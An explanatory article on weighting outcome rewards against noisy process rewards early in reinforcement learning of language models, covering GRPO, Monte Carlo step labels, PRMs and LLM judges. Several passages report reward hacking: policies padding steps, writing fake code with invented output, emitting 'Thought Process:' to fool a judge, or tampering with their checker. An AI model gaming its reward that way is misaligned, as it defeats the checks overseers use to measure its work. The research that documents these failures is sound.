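# Cold-start problems in reward shaping: weighting the outcome reward against a noisy process reward early in training

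## Outcome rewards, process rewards and the cold-start problem

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Reward shaping adds further rewards to the one that defines success, usually because success is too rare to learn from. The designer must decide how much the added rewards should count. This is hardest at the start of training, when the model almost never succeeds and nobody has yet checked the added rewards against its behaviour. Most recent work on this question concerns large language models that learn mathematics, programming or the use of software tools.

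### One problem, scored two ways

Suppose a language model gets this problem: a teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of 14 pupils; how many are left? The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A rollout is one complete attempt at the problem, sampled token by token from those probabilities. Because sampling is random, the same policy can produce quite different rollouts for the same problem.

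An outcome reward is a single score for the final result, here 1 for the answer 18 and 0 for anything else. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. The table shows both for four possible rollouts.

| Rollout | Steps | Outcome reward | Process reward, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 12 = 60; 14 × 3 = 42; 60 − 42 = 18 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 5 × 12 = 60; 14 × 3 = 42; 60 − 42 = 28 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
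| C | 5 + 12 = 17; 14 × 3 = 42; 42 − 17 = 25 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D | 5 × 12 = 50; 14 × 3 = 32; 50 − 32 = 18 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The step scores follow a convention from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is false or that makes the right answer unreachable unless the model undoes it. Steps before the mark count as correct, and the marked step and those after it count as incorrect, so 14 × 3 = 42 earns nothing in rollout C.

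People cannot grade every step of a training run by hand. A fixed rule or a second language model acting as judge can sometimes do it. The common choice in mathematics is a process reward model (PRM), a learned model that scores intermediate steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic version that takes the problem and the partial solution and returns a number between 0 and 1.

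Rollout D earns the full outcome reward because its two errors cancel. An outcome reward accurately scores the final answer but does not check the reasoning behind it. Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers to grade-school word problems had faulty reasoning. Their best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers made a reasoning error in 12.4% of the problems it got right, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based model. Final-answer accuracy differed much less between the two kinds of supervision.

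### From scores to updates

Most of these systems learn by a policy-gradient method. The training program samples rollouts and computes, for each token, a small change to the model's parameters that would make that token more probable. It then multiplies that change by the advantage, which is how much better the rollout or step scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and an advantage of zero produces no change.

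Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Treated as one group, the four rollouts above have outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and D get an advantage of +1 and B and C get −1. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update therefore makes B's two correct steps less probable along with its faulty subtraction, and it reinforces D's bad arithmetic as strongly as A's good arithmetic.

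*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for process rewards. It uses a PRM to score every step in the group, then normalizes all the scores together. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward, so tokens in the same rollout can receive different credit.

### Why the outcome reward gives no update at the start

Now suppose the policy is weaker and all its rollouts fail like B and C. Every outcome reward is 0, so the group mean and every advantage are also 0. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The advantages are also 0 when every rollout succeeds, but that is a problem for the end of training. With a 0/1 outcome reward, only a group with at least one success and one failure produces an update.

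How often that happens depends on the success rate p and the group size G. If the rollouts are independent, all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, state the sum of the two as the chance that a group yields no gradient. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

P(mixed) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
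|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

With groups of eight, a policy that solves 1% of its attempts gets an update from about 8% of groups. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes that the chance of any success in a group is roughly G × p when that product is small, where G is the group size and p is the solve rate. Doubling the group size therefore only doubles the share of useful groups. For half the groups to contain both successes and failures, each prompt needs 69 rollouts at p = 0.01 and nearly 700 at p = 0.001. No amount of sampling helps when p is exactly zero, which *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the dead zone.

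The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard, so it overestimates how many groups are mixed. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 10% and the other half are hopeless. The average is 5%, but only 28% of groups of eight are mixed, rather than 34%. The error can be much larger on real training sets. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, 83% of rollouts earned no reward and 74% of groups had zero advantage throughout. If the exercises were equally hard, only about 48% of groups of four (the size in the paper's worked example) would produce no update at that success rate. The most likely reason for the gap is that the model solved some exercises nearly every time and others almost never.

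Many GRPO programs include a KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this term still moves the parameters when all advantages are zero. However, the penalty carries no information about how to solve the task. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prompt with no correct rollouts also contributes no gradient under the older REINFORCE method or its leave-one-out variant, RLOO.

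In practice, the result is a run that looks stable but doesn't improve. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that was learning to repair bugs in real software projects. Earlier fixes had made the run stable, yet only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the mean reward at step 146 was about 0.18, slightly below its value at step 16. The small training set, about 280 bugs, probably made things worse. Across training checkpoints of two GRPO variants, *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model will fail more problems outright whatever the cause. A common response, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopts, is to keep only the mixed groups. This stops uninformative groups from diluting the update, but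 doesn't save the compute used to generate them.

### What a process reward adds, and what it can get wrong

A process reward can rank failed rollouts. The clearest measurement comes from *SpeechGym*, in which Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a speech-only customer-service agent. With groups of four and an outcome reward alone, 16% of groups produced a gradient. Adding 0.1 for each tool call that executed successfully and subtracting 0.1 for each that failed, while keeping the outcome reward at the last step, raised the share to 99.6%. In their illustration, four failed customer calls that had all scored 0 might now score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. If these scores are treated as whole-rollout rewards, the GRPO formula gives advantages of about +1.2, −1.5, +0.5 and −0.2.

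The agent's success rate on a separately built voice benchmark rose from 24% before training to 53% after. Because the baseline is the untrained model, this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the process reward.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also give direct evidence, in *Save the Good Prefix*, that failed attempts contain steps worth rewarding. They examined 3,000 incorrect rollouts from training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the solution. For 30 competition problems, they then cut failed attempts off just before the first error and sampled 32 continuations from each opening. On 8 problems where 32 fresh attempts had all failed, at least one opening led to a correct answer. Continuing from the openings used many more samples per problem than the fresh attempts did, so additional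 fresh attempts might also have solved some of the eight.

But the quality of an update from a process reward depends on the quality of its scores. For the speech agent, a tool call counts as successful if it runs without an error, even if it doesn't help the caller. The problem is worse when every rollout in a group fails, because each is scored relative to the others. *CoRPO* (2025) observes that under partial-credit scoring a failed attempt gets a positive advantage whenever it beats the group average, and that this is common early in training. If rollouts B and C form a group of two and the reward is the average step score, B scores 2/3, C scores 0, and their advantages are +1 and −1. The update then reinforces every step of B, including the incorrect step 60 − 42 = 28.

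*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and avoided learned outcome and process reward models, on the grounds that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), finds that process reward models are often better than outcome models for choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear when they supply rewards during training.

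Early in training, the outcome reward is usually accurate but rare, while the process reward is frequent but may be wrong. Outcome checkers also make mistakes. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that if a checker errs on 2% of rollouts, a group of eight correct rollouts will appear to contain both successes and failures 15% of the time. The arithmetic is the same for eight incorrect rollouts. If the true success rate is 1%, a checker that wrongly passes 2% of bad answers would produce more false successes than real ones.

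### Writing the mixture

The usual compromise is to add the two rewards, with a mixing coefficient λ as the weight on the process reward. Authors write it in two ways. The first leaves the outcome reward at full strength:

R = R_out + λR_proc.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, use this form, with the sum of the step rewards as R_proc, to train a model that tries to persuade a simulated person. Setting λ to 0 gives back ordinary outcome-only GRPO; their main experiments use 0.5. The second form takes from one reward what it gives to the other:

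R = (1 − λ)R_out + λR_proc.

*Save the Good Prefix* attributes this one to Zou and colleagues (2025), who take R_proc to be the average PRM score over the steps.

The same λ weights the rewards differently in the two formulas. At λ = 0.5, the first gives the outcome reward twice the weight of the process reward, while the second weights them equally. A coefficient of λ in the first formula corresponds to λ/(1 + λ) in the second, so 0.5 becomes one third. Only the second formula can remove the outcome reward, at λ = 1.

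The scale of each reward matters as much as the coefficient. A process reward summed over twenty steps can be twenty times as large as one averaged over them. In the persuasion experiments, the outcome reward runs from −3 for a rejection to +3 for full acceptance, instead of being 0 or 1, and a judge can then adjust it by up to 2 points either way. Normalization inside GRPO can shift the effective weight again. A value of λ taken from another paper is therefore close to meaningless without these details.

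### Two meanings of "cold start"

In reward weighting, the cold start is the opening phase of training, when successes are rare and the process reward has not been fitted to or tested on the behaviour of the policy being trained. *GanitLLM* (Roy Dipta, Mahbub and Najjar, 2026) uses the term in nearly this way, for the case in which a GRPO group contains no correct solution. Elsewhere it often refers to a training stage. In *DeepSeek-R1*, "cold-start data" means thousands of example solutions gathered for use before reinforcement learning, normally in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate them. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "cold-start approach" for the opposite procedure, reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning first.

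The fine-tuning stage eases the problem because it raises p. Raising a policy's success rate from 1% to 5% increases the share of mixed groups of eight from 8% to 34%, with no change to the rewards. Roy Dipta and colleagues needed such a stage to train a model to reason in Bengali, because under ordinary GRPO it had failed to produce any correct answer within its groups. They also ordered the problems roughly from easy to hard. *Wan-R1* (2026) reports much the same for a video model trained to solve mazes. The base model was almost never exactly right, and applying reinforcement learning directly to it gave poor results.

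A policy that starts with a high enough success rate can skip the fine-tuning stage. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, and it began at 15.6% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question, so a training question solved at that rate would produce both correct and incorrect answers about 93% of the time. Fine-tuning requires demonstrations, and it can leave the success rate near zero on the hardest problems, so λ must still be chosen for those problems.

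In roughly this order, the designer has to find out where the process reward's errors come from, test it on rollouts from the policy it will train, decide where in the calculation to combine the two rewards, and choose a value for λ. That value can stay fixed, rise or fall on a schedule, or follow a running measure of reliability. The designer also needs to be able to recognize a wrong choice while there is still time to change it.

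## Why process rewards are unreliable early in training

Errors in a process reward can cancel out over many rollouts, or they can push every update in the same wrong direction. This depends largely on the source of the step scores: a hand-written rule, sampled continuations of the solution, a fixed PRM, a PRM that learns alongside the policy, or a language-model judge. Each source has a different problem at the start of training, and only some of these problems fade as the policy improves.

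### Random error and bias

Suppose a step deserves the score s and the process reward returns s + b + e. The bias b is the same whenever the policy writes that kind of step. The random error e varies around zero, with standard deviation σ. If the random errors are independent, the average of n such scores has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

With b = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the bias and the typical random error of the average are equal after nine scores. After 900 scores, the random error is only 0.01, but the bias is still 0.1. Reinforcement learning does this averaging automatically, because each update combines many rollouts and a run makes many updates.

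For scores of 0 or 1, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, give a related formula. Let f₊ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong work that scores 1, and f₋ the false-negative rate, the share of right work that scores 0. If errors depend only on whether the work is right, the average score is

f₊ + (1 − f₊ − f₋) × r,

where r is 1 for right work and 0 for wrong work. Subtracting the group's average removes f₊, because every rollout in the group shares it. The remaining signal is the true one multiplied by J = 1 − f₊ − f₋. Error rates of 20% and 30% give J = 0.5, so the policy gets half the signal but still learns in the right direction. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the scale again.)

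The formula fails when errors depend on what the policy writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker whose mistakes they controlled. Moderate random mistakes delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. They then made the checker accept any response that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct arithmetic and put the word in front. With "python", it wrote imitation code and made up the output. Final accuracy was 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a clean checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. This checker judged final answers, whereas a step score gives a policy several chances per rollout to collect a mistaken reward.

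Random errors in the reward still harm training. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and one Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, even though J was 0.4. The harm is greater in a cold start because the policy has had few informative updates over which the errors could cancel out.

### Hand-written rules

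The simplest process rewards depend on something easy to detect, such as another step, a keyword or a line that matches a reference solution. A policy can produce these without making progress. If every step earns 0.1, the correct three-step solution to the pencil problem earns 0.3, while an aimless six-step attempt earns 0.6. If the program counts each line as a step, adding line breaks raises the reward. Zheng and colleagues warn that models can exploit step-level rewards by writing long but empty intermediate steps.

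Line breaks are also a poor guide to where the reasoning happens. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that a model's confidence in its next token is particularly high at line breaks, which suggests that line breaks are rarely decision points. They instead placed step boundaries at the 2% of tokens where confidence was lowest. These tended to fall inside mathematical expressions, at the choice of a noun or at the final answer.

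Matching against a reference solution also penalizes correct work. The pencil problem has another correct solution: 60 ÷ 3 = 20, 20 − 14 = 6, 6 × 3 = 18. Only its final number appears as a result in the reference, so a rule that compares lines would give it no credit. Checkers reject correct work even when they compare only final answers, which have far fewer valid forms than a line of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference.

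All of this is bias, and training cannot reduce it because the rule never changes. How much harm it does at the start depends on what the policy already writes. In the arithmetic experiments, the loss of accuracy depended on how often the trigger appeared at the start and how much advantage it brought. A policy cannot learn to use a trigger it never produces, but it can learn very fast if it produces the trigger occasionally. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50.

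Policies are more likely to learn such shortcuts during a cold start. Gupta and Joshi report that policies able to tamper with their own checker succeed at it most easily when legitimate reward is scarce. When no attempt in a group succeeds, the rule alone determines which attempts the update reinforces.

### Monte Carlo step estimates

A Monte Carlo step estimate replaces the rule with a measurement. A model finishes the same partial solution k times, and the score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If the true chance of success from that point is v, the estimate equals v on average, so its sampling error is random. The typical size of that error, called the standard error, is

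√(v(1 − v)/k).

The chance that all k continuations fail and the step scores exactly zero is (1 − v)^k. With four continuations per step, the figures are:

| True success chance v | Steps that score exactly 0 | Standard error | Standard error ÷ v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.050 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 81% | 0.109 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 0.200 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.250 | 0.5 |

The standard error of a step's estimated success probability is smallest in absolute terms when success is rare, but it is then several times larger than the probability itself. Suppose one step leaves the policy with a 5% chance of success and a better step leaves it with 10%. With four continuations each, the better step scores higher in about 29% of comparisons and lower in about 13%. The rest are ties, nearly all of them between two zeros. When the success probability is 5%, reducing the standard error to half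 that probability takes 76 continuations per step, or 6,080 per prompt for a group of eight ten-step rollouts.

Most of this error averages out if the training program samples new continuations throughout the run, and a designer can measure how much of it reaches the update. The error is harder to remove when the estimates are used as labels to train a PRM. Many PRM builders use hard labels, which are 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if all fail, instead of soft labels, which keep the fraction that succeed. A hard label's average value is 1 − (1 − v)^k instead of v, so averaging repeated labels does not remove the error.

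With eight continuations, a correct step from which the model succeeds 5% of the time gets the label 0 in 66% of cases. An incorrect step from which the model recovers 30% of the time gets the label 1 in 94% of cases. Using 32 continuations lowers the first error rate to 19% but raises the second to nearly 100%.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, nevertheless recommend this lenient rule. As they required more of the eight continuations to succeed, the resulting PRMs got steadily worse. But their continuations came from specialized mathematics models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. A weak policy has a much lower v, so the result may not carry over to a cold start.

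Whether a zero is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish PRMs that predict eventual success from PRMs that judge whether a step is correct. A low score for a correct step is wrong as a judgement of the step, but it can be an accurate forecast if the current policy would probably fail from there. Forecasts are useful in training because they favour openings that the policy can already finish. However, they also discourage sound steps towards solutions it cannot yet complete, and these are the steps a policy most needs to learn at a cold start.

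*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined when labels based on a model's continuations differ from human labels. Four models labeled solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error, by sampling eight continuations per step. The paper also recorded how often each model solved each question from scratch. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from questions the model rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that placed it too late came mostly from questions the model usually solved, because it could repair the error and still reach the answer. For a Llama model, these late labels were spread more evenly across questions.

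To correct for a weak model's low estimates, Ding and colleagues divide each step's estimate by the model's success rate on the whole question and cap the result at 1. If the model succeeds 10% of the time both from a correct step and on the whole question, that step scores 1. But they label steps only for questions above a minimum success rate, so the hopeless problems that cause a cold start get no labels.

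A larger model does not solve the problem either. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen models with human judgements. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%, and the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63%. In one case, discarding successes in which the model had explicitly corrected the step being labelled raised accuracy from 61% to 71%, which supports the view that self-correction causes many of the false positives.

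The damage is greatest on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on different kinds of labels and tested them on ProcessBench. The score is F1, which here is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts one with no errors.

| Source of labels | Solutions labelled | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) |
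|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimates | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Monte Carlo labels gave the best result on easy problems and the worst on hard ones. If the current policy generates the continuations, the labels should therefore underestimate steps less as the policy's success rate rises during training. However, they can also overestimate steps more, because a stronger policy corrects more errors.

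### Frozen process reward models

A frozen PRM is trained before the policy's training starts, usually on solutions from capable models, such as the mathematics models that Zhang and colleagues used. A weak policy may repeat itself, write malformed expressions or abandon a problem halfway, and the PRM's training data may contain few steps like these. This mismatch between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

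The mismatch changes during training. It may narrow at first, if the policy comes to resemble the models that generated the PRM's data, and widen later as reinforcement learning makes the policy's outputs less like that data. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that uses process rewards, in which an offline PRM lost accuracy as training went on.

PRMs also tend to overestimate the chance that a partial solution will end in success, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) both report. That chance depends on which model completes the solution. From the same partial solution, a strong model might reach the answer 80% of the time and a weak policy only 10% of the time, so a PRM trained on the strong model's continuations would greatly overestimate the weak policy's chance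 of success.

A PRM that overscores every step by the same amount does little harm under GRPO, because subtracting the average removes the excess. If it overscores only some steps, the ranking changes and the update reinforces the wrong steps. *EST-PRM* (2026) provides evidence of such uneven errors from tests on 4,687 reasoning chains that had been altered without affecting their correctness. Of the five public PRMs tested, Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to changes of position, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM were most sensitive to inflating the number of steps. Because each PRM errs in a consistent pattern, scoring more rollouts with it will not help.

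*Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two PRMs gave stable scores when only the style of a solution changed, but were much less consistent at detecting faulty logic. The Qwen PRM partly detected invented reasoning but did not penalize reasoning that belonged to a different question, and the Skywork PRM showed the opposite pattern. *Reward Under Attack* suggests that PRMs may mainly detect text that sounds like reasoning. Stability on a fixed test set also may not hold for a policy trained against the PRM. In one GRPO experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of the reward gained against a PRM disappeared once the policy's responses were rephrased.

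### What PRISM found about bias in PRMs

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) traces much of PRMs' tendency to accept wrong steps to their training labels. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human step labels, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are, because a solution with one wrong step still has many right ones. The usual training method scores each step separately, so a PRM can do well by approving most of them. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones.

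False positives do more lasting damage than false negatives. Suppose a program samples N solutions, each correct with probability p, and picks one that the reward model approves. If the reward model never rejects correct work, then as N grows the chance of picking a correct solution approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)f₊).

When the false-positive rate f₊ is 69%, this ceiling is 59% for a policy that succeeds half the time and 7% for one that succeeds 5% of the time. The same false-positive rate does far more damage at a cold start because nearly all the solutions the reward model could approve are wrong. These figures apply a step-level error rate to whole solutions, which is a simplification. If the reward model makes only false negatives, more sampling compensates for them, and the chance approaches 100%.

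The result concerns selection among finished samples, but a related problem arises in training. When a KL penalty of strength β keeps the policy near a reference, the optimal policy gives each step a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). With β = 0.1, an undeserved extra reward of 0.3 makes a bad step about 20 times more likely relative to its alternatives.

Agrawal and colleagues propose PRISM, a method that trains a process reward model (PRM) to score a correct next step higher than an incorrect one for the same partial solution. To get enough difficult pairs without new human labels, they use a later step from the same solution as the incorrect choice, which may be true but comes too early. Training moves from easy pairs to harder ones. On PRMBench, the false-positive rate fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the false-negative rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%.

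They then used each PRM as the reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. With PRISM instead of the original PRM, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K, from 3.6% to 9.6% on the AMC competition, and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500. It fell slightly on Minerva and OlympiadBench, and both policies scored zero on AIME. Reducing false positives clearly helped on GSM8K, but the evidence for a general improvement in reasoning is weak.

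Gupta and Joshi's survey also lists an experiment in which a policy of the same size, trained with a PRM as its outcome reward, fell from 71.11% to 31.16% on GSM8K. The lower figure matches the original PRM's result in the PRISM comparison. If both figures come from the same run, PRISM reduced the accuracy lost to a bad reward but did not eliminate the loss.

### Process reward models trained alongside the policy

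Retraining the PRM on the policy's own rollouts reduces the distribution shift, but the PRM can learn what success looks like only from rollouts that succeed. If the policy succeeds in 1% of attempts, 10,000 rollouts contain about 100 successful ones. If every rollout fails, every label is zero and the PRM can't learn to distinguish a promising step from a useless one.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, presents a framework of this kind, AgentPRM. It repeats three stages:

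1. The current policy attempts many tasks. For each action in each situation, the program averages the discounted outcome rewards of all the attempts that passed through it.
2. The PRM learns to predict those averages.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to choose actions that the PRM scores highly.

Choudhury tested process reward models (PRMs) on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. The gains appeared only after about 150 training steps in the first round, but within the first 150 in the second. Choudhury suggests this is because the second PRM had more successful attempts to learn from. The second round also started from a better policy, so the comparison does not isolate the PRM's contribution.

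Training a process reward model (PRM) on too few rollouts can make the policy worse. In a separate experiment with a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, the policy's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury attributes the drop to noise in the PRM. Blending in estimates based on 70,000 rollouts from a moderately good reference policy made learning steady, and success reached 82%. This result fits that explanation, but the reference policy also supplied new information about how to play, which could account for some of the improvement.

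Training a process reward model (PRM) on Monte Carlo estimates can turn random sampling error into something closer to bias. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that a PRM trained to predict the success rate of a few continuations from a step may overfit the sampling noise. If it does, it will give the same wrong score every time the policy writes that step, until someone retrains it on new data.

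AgentPRM therefore limits how far each new policy can move. Round i trains the policy that maximizes

expected PRM score − β × KL(new policy, policy from round i − 1).

The second term is a KL penalty of strength β. AgentPRM compares the policy with the one whose rollouts trained the current PRM, whereas many systems use the original fine-tuned model throughout training. The PRM can become less accurate as the new policy moves away from the old one, because the new policy may reach situations missing from the PRM's training data. The PRM's targets also record what happened when the old policy finished the task, and a very different policy might finish it differently. The program collects new rollouts after each round, so the policy can still change a lot over many small steps.

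The constraint has a drawback at a cold start, because it keeps the policy close to one that rarely succeeds. Choudhury's experiments do not show how large this drawback is, since supervised fine-tuning had already brought the starting policy to a success rate of about 65%.

### Language-model judges

A judge can score the first rollout without being trained on the policy's successes. Its main fault is leniency towards steps that read well. Zhang and colleagues report that, on ProcessBench's Omni-MATH problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct passed 90.9% of the flawless solutions but found the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones. The reasoning model o1-mini found it in 74.8%. Both models date from 2024, and the gap between them suggests that a stronger judge can remove much of this bias.

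Very little text may be enough to fool a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols or generic opening phrases raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Using several judges only partly helps, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

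A policy may be easiest to judge at a cold start, because a weak model's mistakes are often obvious. Gupta and Joshi cite a test outside reinforcement learning in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. They also report a training run in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%, while a stronger judge showed no such trend.

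The table shows how each error is likely to develop. Where the evidence comes from fixed test sets, the entry in the last column is an inference about training.

| Source of process reward | Main error at the start | Type | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Pays for signs of progress; rejects unfamiliar correct steps | Bias | Persists, and grows if the policy learns to trigger it |
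| Monte Carlo estimate, soft | Most steps score zero when success is rare | Random | Shrinks relative to v as success rises, if the current policy writes new continuations |
| Monte Carlo estimate, hard | Marks correct steps wrong when the policy cannot finish them; marks repairable errors correct | Bias, plus random error | Underestimates shrink; overestimates can grow |
| Frozen PRM | Meets unfamiliar steps; approves too many wrong ones | Bias | Persists; may narrow at first, then grow as the policy moves away |
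| PRM trained alongside the policy | Has few successes to learn from | Random in the labels, fixed in the PRM until retraining | Shrinks with more successes; grows between retrainings if the policy moves too far |
| Language-model judge | Accepts fluent but wrong steps | Bias | Persists, and can grow as the policy's mistakes become harder to spot |

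## Testing a process reward before giving it weight

Many of these errors show up before the process reward changes the policy. Scoring attempts that the starting policy has already made is the check that takes the least compute. A gradient test takes more because it needs extra sampling, and trial training runs take the most.

Published accuracy figures can't replace these checks. Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models cites one study in which a moderately accurate reward model trained a better language model than a more accurate one did, and another in which reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of very different quality. Agrawal and colleagues argue for judging a PRM by what a policy learns from it.

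### Ranking failed rollouts

Nearly every rollout fails at a cold start, so a useful process reward has to separate better failures from worse ones. To check whether it does, the designer samples groups of rollouts from the starting policy, keeps the groups with no successes and scores their rollouts with the process reward.

The scores must at least differ within a group. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, treat a rollout's reward as an outcome O plus a weighted process score Φ. With weight λ on Φ and 1 on O, the variance of the reward within a group is

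Var(R) = Var(O) + λ²Var(Φ) + 2λCov(O, Φ).

When every rollout fails, the reward variance is just λ²Var(Φ). If all the failures also get the same process score, GRPO learns nothing from them, whatever the weight. Li and Shi expect penalties for detectable bad actions to vary early in training, because some rollouts take the bad action and others don't. A bonus for progress varies only if the rollouts reach different stages of the task.

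Variation alone does not make a reward useful for solving the task. Li and Shi penalized a 4-billion-parameter model for destructive commands on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, but the penalty did not solve the cold-start problem. The success rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% with the outcome reward alone, a difference within the noise.

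The designer therefore also needs an independent measure of how far each failure got. In mathematics, a person can mark the first error. For an agent, a program can count completed subgoals. Kendall's tau then compares the two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose four failed rollouts completed 3, 2, 1 and 0 subgoals, and the process reward gave them 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Two of the six pairs are in the right order, so τ is −0.33. The rollout that completed nothing would get the largest advantage, about +1.2. The comparison should stay within groups, as in GRPO, because a reward can rank rollouts well across problems just by being higher on easy problems.

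The test result also depends on which policy produced the rollouts. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tested a reward model for robots and found a much lower τ on random behaviour than on expert behaviour, although the model had trained on both. Random attempts all earn low rewards, so their order depends on small differences. A policy that learns from scratch starts with attempts like these, so a test on expert solutions would overstate how well the reward ranks its early attempts.

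The test set should include failures that resemble progress. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that most of the progress models it evaluated track elapsed time rather than the state of the task when the two diverge. *Robometer* (2026) lists useful cases: the robot drops or spills something, stalls or oscillates, or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction.

*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a group of four failures scored by changes in what the agent observes. The top-ranked agent is going in circles. Counting only first visits avoids this, but such a score can still rank a failure above a success. If progress is measured as new states per step, a five-step success that reaches two new states scores 0.4, while a ten-step failure that reaches six scores 0.6. A few successes therefore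 also belong in the test set, if the policy has produced any.

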